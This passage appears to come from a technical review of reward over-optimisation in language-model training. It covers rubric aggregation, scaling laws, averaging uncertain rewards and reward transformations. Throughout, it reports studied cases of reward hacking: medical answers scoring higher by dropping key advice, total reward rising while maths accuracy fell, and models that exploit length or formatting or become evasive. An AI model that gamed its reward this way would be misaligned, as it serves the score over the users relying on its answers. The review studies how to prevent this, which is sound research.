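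Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model from a different family. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the highest gold reward each could achieve on new prompts. At every size, this peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M rises by 0.41 between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and by 0.36 between 10,000 and 100,000, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less reward than the one before. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well.

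They explain the curve by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many independent, normally distributed rewards. The highest of N such rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), where σ is their standard deviation. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to any one prompt, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Limiting the KL divergence to K also caps the gain at σ√(2K). Designers should therefore let K grow only as fast as log M.

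This theory, like Marklund and colleagues' proof about fixed proxies, assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a designer who knew the correct functional form might do better than the bound. The experiments therefore support the predicted curve for neural-network proxies, but do not show that proxies of every functional form must follow it.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well when the win rate as judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

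Yu and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers. With 512 candidate answers, the penalty raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 9.6 percentage points, to 81.1%. On the harder reasoning tasks it raised accuracy by 9.3 points, to 11.0%, but choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. The penalty thus prevented much of the damage without a larger or differently shaped reward model.

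### Weighted sums and overall scores

Rubrics allow a more direct test of functional form, because researchers can keep the criteria fixed and change only the method of combining them. Most of these studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weighted sum of the criteria or the judge's overall score as the reward. The weighted sum used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. The overall score gave the best results, but according to the paper, a weighted sum offers more control and is easier to interpret.

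What the judge knew made a large difference. In the next comparison the form stayed the same, with the judge always giving one overall score, while its information varied. The results are for 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians:

| Information given to the judge | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
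| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubrics thus added up to 12 points without any change in the form of the reward.

Combining a weighted sum of rubric scores with an overall score may be better than using either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the weighted sum reached 77.0 on RewardBench 2, the overall score 80.0 and the combination 84.7. This test measured only how well each reward picked out good answers, so it doesn't show which would be safest to maximise.

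For medical training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives stronger evidence against the weighted sum. Training on the weighted sum more than halved a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the held-out physicians' criteria. Replacing the sum with one overall score based on the same criteria recovered nearly 40% of the drop. Neither changing the weights nor making the answers 42% shorter helped. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

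The paper's own method, ProRubric, adds a failure clause to each of the all-or-nothing groups described earlier. If the answer does what the clause names, such as delaying urgent care, the group earns no credit. This raised the held-out score by 10.8 points, to 36.8, which recovers 38% of the loss, about as much as the overall score did. The 4-billion-parameter model still scored well below its level before training. The advantage persisted in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

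A simple test exposed the weighted sum's weakness before any training. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each reward gained or lost:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
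| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, so only larger changes are informative. Under the weighted sum, a model could raise its reward by deleting the key advice and mentioning an extra item.

These results seem to conflict with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where training on a weighted sum improved medical answers. But that paper measured success with HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and scores of that kind also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The harm there appeared only on separate criteria for whether the answer got the main decision right.

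The results of training on a weighted sum also depend on the task. When two judge models compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum in 66% and 94% of pairs. For creative and other writing, they preferred the untrained model in under 2% of pairs. Adding up separate merits may be reasonable for an essay, but extra advice in a medical answer can't make up for missing an emergency.

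Rubrics can also give too little weight to what an answer should leave out. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) trained models on rubrics that mostly reward good content. Their answers then met more of the criteria for including good content (up 15.0 percentage points) but fewer of the criteria for avoiding bad content (down 3.2 points). With a reward that also penalised unnecessary content, answers improved nearly as much on the first kind and by 5.7 points on the second.

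### All-or-nothing rewards

The strictest way to combine criteria is to give a reward of 1 if an answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. For training a model to follow complex instructions, *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared this reward with the fraction of criteria met and with an equal mix of the two. The all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, the fraction to 53.6 and the mix to 55.7. The benchmark's scoring also emphasises meeting every criterion, so part of the all-or-nothing reward's advantage probably came from matching the test.

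*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared a rubric reward with a reward of 0 or 1 for the final outcome. Under the 0-or-1 reward, most groups of answers received only zeros, which left the 7-billion-parameter model with little to learn from. The rubric reward led to steady improvement and the best results on a test covering many subjects.

The difficulty of the task could explain the difference. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If each of eight answers has a 20% chance of earning a reward of 1, the group contains both ones and zeros 83% of the time. If the chance is 1%, that falls to 8%. A strict reward may therefore represent people's preferences correctly and still be a poor training signal for a model that rarely succeeds.

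### Fixed and learned weights

Replacing one sensible set of rubric weights with another has usually made little difference. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that a judge model chose for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights improved safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points and changed usefulness by at most 1 point. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) varied the ratio between two rubric rewards from 5:3 to 3:5 and found differences of at most 1.3%. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so having the other criteria mattered more than ranking their importance.

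Weights that respond to the model's current answers have had larger effects. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates how sharply each question separates stronger students from weaker ones. They treated criteria as questions and the quality of an answer as the student's ability. On hard medical and scientific criteria, their reward beat a sum with preassigned weights by 2.8 to 5.6 points. At any given quality level, the slope of the log-likelihood in this kind of model is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts minus a constant, so the method mainly changes the weights rather than the functional form.

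*CompoWorld* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that the model rarely meets. The weight of criterion j is proportional to λ + 1 − pⱼ, where pⱼ is the fraction of answers to a prompt that meet the criterion and λ is a constant. The model trained this way scored lower at the start than one trained without reweighting (about 0.63 against 0.68), but higher by the end of training (0.75 against 0.70).

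Each update uses a weighted sum, but changing the weights between updates has the same effect as using a curved reward. λ + 1 − p is the slope of (λ + 1)p − p²/2, which has diminishing returns. Up to a common scale, the method therefore follows the slope of a reward that favours balance between criteria. The improvement is as much evidence for that curved form as for better weights.

Fan and colleagues also changed the shape of the reward while still adding up scores for each criterion. They found that a judge's raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when differences in reward gain favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Their method flattens very high and very low scores before adding them up, which limits how much any one criterion can separate two answers. Of the methods they compared, it gave the most accurate rankings, and training with it gave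 the best score on a writing benchmark.

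## Building uncertainty about shape into the reward

Most of those experiments fixed the form of the reward before training. A designer who doesn't know the right form can instead list several candidate rewards, give each a probability, and have the system maximise their probability-weighted average.

### Averaging the candidates

Suppose candidate reward Rᵢ has probability pᵢ, and the system will learn nothing more about which candidate is correct. Let d(π) list policy π's discounted visit counts. The policy's expected total under Rᵢ is d(π) · Rᵢ, and its average over the candidates is

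Σ pᵢ (d(π) · Rᵢ) = d(π) · (Σ pᵢRᵢ) = d(π) · R̄,

where R̄ is the mean reward. This holds for every policy, so the best policy under R̄ also has the highest expected true reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour. The designer can then discard the individual candidates and solve one ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

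Maximizing the mean reward is not enough if the system can learn more about the true reward. Suppose a pupil needs either only maths or only reading, with equal probability, and each useful hour is worth 1. Under the mean reward, every way of dividing 10 hours between the two subjects is worth 5. Spending one hour finding out which subject the pupil needs would make the other nine hours worth 9, but the fixed mean reward gives that hour no value.

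*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports another objection, that the best policy under the mean reward can contradict the expert's behaviour. This can happen when the designer allows for mistakes by the expert and so gives some probability to rewards under which the expert did badly. If the expert's policy is optimal under every candidate reward, it is also optimal under the mean, so the contradiction can't arise. The contradiction is a drawback if the goal is to explain the expert's behaviour, but the theorem requires only that the probabilities are right.

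Averaging doesn't always produce a compromise. If the weight on maths is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.32, and reading gets the rest, the mean reward is 0.51a + 0.49b. This average is still linear, so the tutoring system again assigns all 10 hours to maths.

### When an extreme is the right choice

Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that going to an extreme can be right, even when it looks like an example of Goodhart's law. In his example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. One candidate reward gives 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. If the left candidate has a 50.1% probability of being correct, maximising the mean reward keeps the robot in the left square forever.

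Armstrong considers someone who wants the robot on the right but doesn't yet know which candidate will get the higher probability. This person has an even chance of the full reward if the robot always goes to the likelier square, whereas a robot that moves back and forth wastes turns in the centre. The person should therefore accept the extreme policy in advance, even though they would object after learning the probabilities.

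Diminishing returns change the optimal policy. Armstrong supposes that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). This value falls slowly and is still 0.13 after 1,000 turns, yet the optimal policy now keeps returning to both squares for any nonzero probabilities.

A compromise can also be the best choice with linear returns if it is good enough. If the centre square gave 0.7 under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one, its mean reward would be 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square.

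Armstrong concludes that designers needn't unduly fear Goodhart effects under four conditions:

- The system maximises the probability-weighted mean, not just the most likely candidate.
- The true reward is among the candidates and doesn't get an unduly low probability, for example because it is complex.
- The candidates are on comparable scales.
- If the true reward has diminishing returns, the learning process explicitly includes them.

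The tutoring example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose the candidates are 0.51a + 0.49b, with a probability of 51%, and √a + √b, with 49%. Maximising only the likelier one gives 10 hours of maths, which loses 29% if the square-root reward is true. Maximising the mean gives about 5.5 hours of maths and loses 0.1% in the same case. If the square-root reward had a probability of only 10%, the system would still choose about 8 hours of maths and 2 of reading, and lose 5%. With a probability of zero, it would choose 10 hours of maths again. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure, which seems right, because averaging can't recover a shape the designer left out.

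### Putting the candidates on a common scale

The third condition is easy to overlook. The linear candidates 0.51a + 0.49b and 51a + 49b rank every plan and every gamble over plans identically, so nothing in those preferences determines which one to put in the average. The choice of units can nevertheless decide the plan. The table gives the result of mixing the linear and square-root candidates equally:

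| Scaling | Hours of maths and reading | Loss if the square-root reward is true | Loss if the linear reward is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5.45, 4.55 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Linear candidate multiplied by 100 | 9.95, 0.05 | 24% | 0.02% |
| Equal range over all plans of up to 10 hours | 5.39, 4.61 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Equal range over plans of exactly 10 hours | 7.46, 2.54 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Equal variance over plans of exactly 10 hours | 6.93, 3.07 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

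In the second row, the system accepts a possible loss of 24% to avoid one of 1.8%, although the designer considers the two rewards equally likely. The last three rows normalise the candidates by setting their ranges or variances equal before averaging them, so multiplying a candidate by 100 has no effect.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay worried that candidates with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average. This can happen even when the original units look reasonable. If the budget were 10,000 hours instead of 10, the mix in the first row would put 96% of the hours into maths, because the linear candidate's total grows in proportion to the budget, while the square-root candidate's grows only with the budget's square root. The loss under the square-root reward would be 17%. Armstrong replied that the designer should renormalise such candidates. Giving the candidates equal ranges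 over all plans within the budget restores the 54:46 split at any budget.

The commenter also pointed out that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate can cause milder versions of the same problem. Normalisation doesn't solve this.

It is also unclear which normalisation is best. Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, considers a theory in which the value of a population doubles with each extra person. Without normalisation, that theory can determine the choice even if it is extremely unlikely to be true.

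Armstrong finds that equal ranges have the best formal properties. For example, listing the same option twice changes a candidate's variance but not its range. A commenter objects that the range can depend on a worst case that nobody would ever choose. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively prefers equal variances, because they follow from natural ways to make precise the idea that each theory should have an equal say.

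The choice depends as much on the set of options as on the method. In the table, leaving out plans that use fewer than 10 hours changes the equal-range choice from 5.39 hours of maths to 7.46. The same paper shows that normalising separately for each decision can produce cycles, in which the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It recommends normalising once across all the decisions that might arise, but the designer then has to specify how likely each decision is.

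### Curving the reward

A designer can also apply a curve to an existing reward model instead of averaging several shapes. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve from the aim of producing "good" answers, meaning ones that people would prefer to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with reward r beats a reference with reward r_ref with probability σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function.

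Language-model training usually maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model π₀. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(u(y)/β),

where u is the reward used in training. To make each answer's probability proportional to π₀(y) × P(good)^(1/β), u must be the logarithm of P(good), which gives the log-sigmoid transformation:

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

u rises almost one for one with r when r is far below the reference, and levels off when r is far above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

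Adding the transformed rewards for several properties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both. An answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 then scores higher than one with 0.45 and 0.99, because the products are 0.81 and about 0.45. The sum of the raw rewards is the same for both answers. The transformed sum therefore acts like a logical AND, as the multiplicative form does.

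Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they tested one property at a time, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the original model. The resulting models also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

For the combined reward, the transformed sum was compared with the best of nine weighted sums. It did better even close to the original model, where there was little over-optimisation, so the logical AND probably accounts for some of the gain. However, an answer counted as a success only if it beat the original model's median on both properties, which favours a reward with the same structure.

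The reference value also matters because the Bradley–Terry model determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so a curve with a fixed reference would bend in a different place on each prompt. Wang and colleagues used "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th-percentile reward among the original model's answers to the same prompt. Neither the log-sigmoid curve nor subtracting a per-prompt reference helped without the other.

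Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start instead from the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, more of a good is always better but returns diminish. The value of an extra unit falls towards zero when someone has a great deal and grows without limit when they have almost nothing. For a reward r and an acceptable level τ, the transformed reward is

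- k(r − τ), if r is at most τ
- ((r − τ + 1)^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c), if r is above τ.

Here k is the penalty rate below the acceptable level τ, and c determines how quickly returns diminish above it. When c is 1, the second formula becomes log(r − τ + 1). The slope below τ is constant, so the transformation doesn't meet the last Inada condition.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied this curve to the harmlessness reward of a 2-billion-parameter model and added an unchanged helpfulness reward. They tried several settings and chose k = 2, c = 1 and τ = 0. A larger model then compared the answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The first two columns of results count a tie as half a win, and the last two exclude ties:

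| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, no ties | Helpfulness, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2r below zero, log(1 + r) above | 61% | 52% | 75% | 52% |
| r below zero, log(1 + r) above | 57% | 27% | 88% | 7% |
| 2r below zero, r above | 57% | 59% | 65% | 60% |

In the second row, the model became very evasive. The third row has only a steeper slope below zero, with no smooth curve, and does about as well as the first. Its average over the two properties is slightly higher if ties count as half a win and slightly lower if they don't. The experiment therefore supports penalising harmful answers more steeply, but gives little support for the logarithm.

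### What evidence selects a curve

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations on another 2-billion-parameter model. Their own method uses σ(r − r_ref) itself, without the logarithm, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. The table gives the rate at which each trained model beat the starting model after an adjustment for length:

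| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid reward, which had worked well for Wang and colleagues, left the model slightly worse than it started. A linear rescaling achieved about 95% of the sigmoid's improvement over the unchanged reward. At any given moment, such a rescaling doesn't change how answers or gambles are ranked, so this gain can't come from describing diminishing returns better.

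Scale and stability are more likely explanations. When rewards are smaller, the penalty for moving away from the original model has more influence, and Fu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in that penalty also raised the win rate. Their training algorithm uses a second network to predict future reward, and large rewards make that network unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no such network.

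Applying a curve to the reward can improve results even when the designer already knows the true reward, so the curve that trains best may not be the one that describes people's preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a soft threshold of suitable strength serves a user at least as well as training on the user's own utility. This is because training also penalises the model for changing, which the user doesn't care about. Suppose three answers are equally likely at first and have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 1, training on those utilities gives an average utility of 0.66, while training on rewards of 0, 0 and 1 gives 0.68. The second set of rewards undervalues the middle answer but makes the best one more likely.

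*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, notes that applying an increasing curve to the chance of success shifts effort between problems when training averages over many, though it doesn't change the best policy on a single problem. With a logarithm, for example, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about six times as much to the training objective as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

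Other recent methods choose the reward's shape based on what the criteria mean. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) asks the designer to classify each part of an objective as a gate, which must hold, or a quality, which adds value. The method then multiplies the gates and adds the qualities. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, approximates a logical AND with a geometric mean or a smooth version of the minimum. If two scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a small increase in the lower score raises the geometric mean about nine times as much as the same increase in the higher one.

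Liu, Dong and colleagues (*GDPO*, 2026) report that a model may concentrate on an easy criterion whatever the weights are. They recommend giving credit for the easy criterion only when the harder one reaches a set level, which they found worked better than increasing the harder criterion's weight. They also normalise each criterion's scores separately before adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies the method to music, explains that otherwise the criteria whose scores vary most can dominate the sum.

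In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for correct answers to maths problems, correct format and suitable length. Over five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their remedy gives more weight to criteria that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% after training with changing weights. But the format score was 70% with changing weights, compared with 94% with fixed weights, and the average over the three criteria was also lower. The changing weights are an improvement only because accuracy matters more than format, which the original equal weights did not reflect.

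Wang et al., Maura-Rivero et al. and Fu et al. all started from reward models fitted to comparisons between answers. Such comparisons show the reward's curvature only under an assumed link function, so these experiments are better evidence about which curves work well in training than about how people's returns diminish.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A limit on how far training moves the system makes the shape of the reward matter less. Suppose the tutoring system starts by choosing a random split of the 10 hours, and training penalises the KL divergence from this policy with strength β. If the true reward is √a + √b, the average true reward after training is:

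| Strength of the penalty, β | Trained on the true reward | Trained on 0.51a + 0.49b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.28 | 4.22 |
| 0.1 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| 0.01 | 4.47 | 3.71 |
| No penalty | 4.47 | 3.16 |

The loss from the wrong shape is 1.31 without a penalty but only 0.06 when β is 1. However, the random policy already scores 4.22, so the linear reward never improves on it. A strong penalty also prevents most of the gain from the right reward. The penalty's strength depends on the reward's scale as well. Multiplying the linear reward by 100 with β = 1 has the same effect as setting β to 0.01.

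Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect this limit to averaging. They replace an uncertain reward with

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the candidate rewards for an answer. As β grows, this approaches the candidates' mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches their minimum, the choice made by max–min methods. If eight of ten candidates give an answer 1 and two give it 0, the result is 0.79 with β = 10, 0.70 with β = 1 and 0.16 with β = 0.1. The designer can thus rely on the mean when the penalty is strong and grow more cautious as it weakens. This is a choice to be cautious, because the mean still gives the highest expected reward at any β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty and for caution only for simplicity, and they report no training experiments.

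A tight enough limit on the KL divergence guarantees that the average reward can't change much, whatever the reward's shape. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is at most K, the average of any reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, the average true reward can fall by at most 0.1, even if the reward model omits an important attribute. Once K reaches 2, the bound is 1, which is the reward's full range, so it no longer guarantees anything. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues compared had a divergence of about 14.
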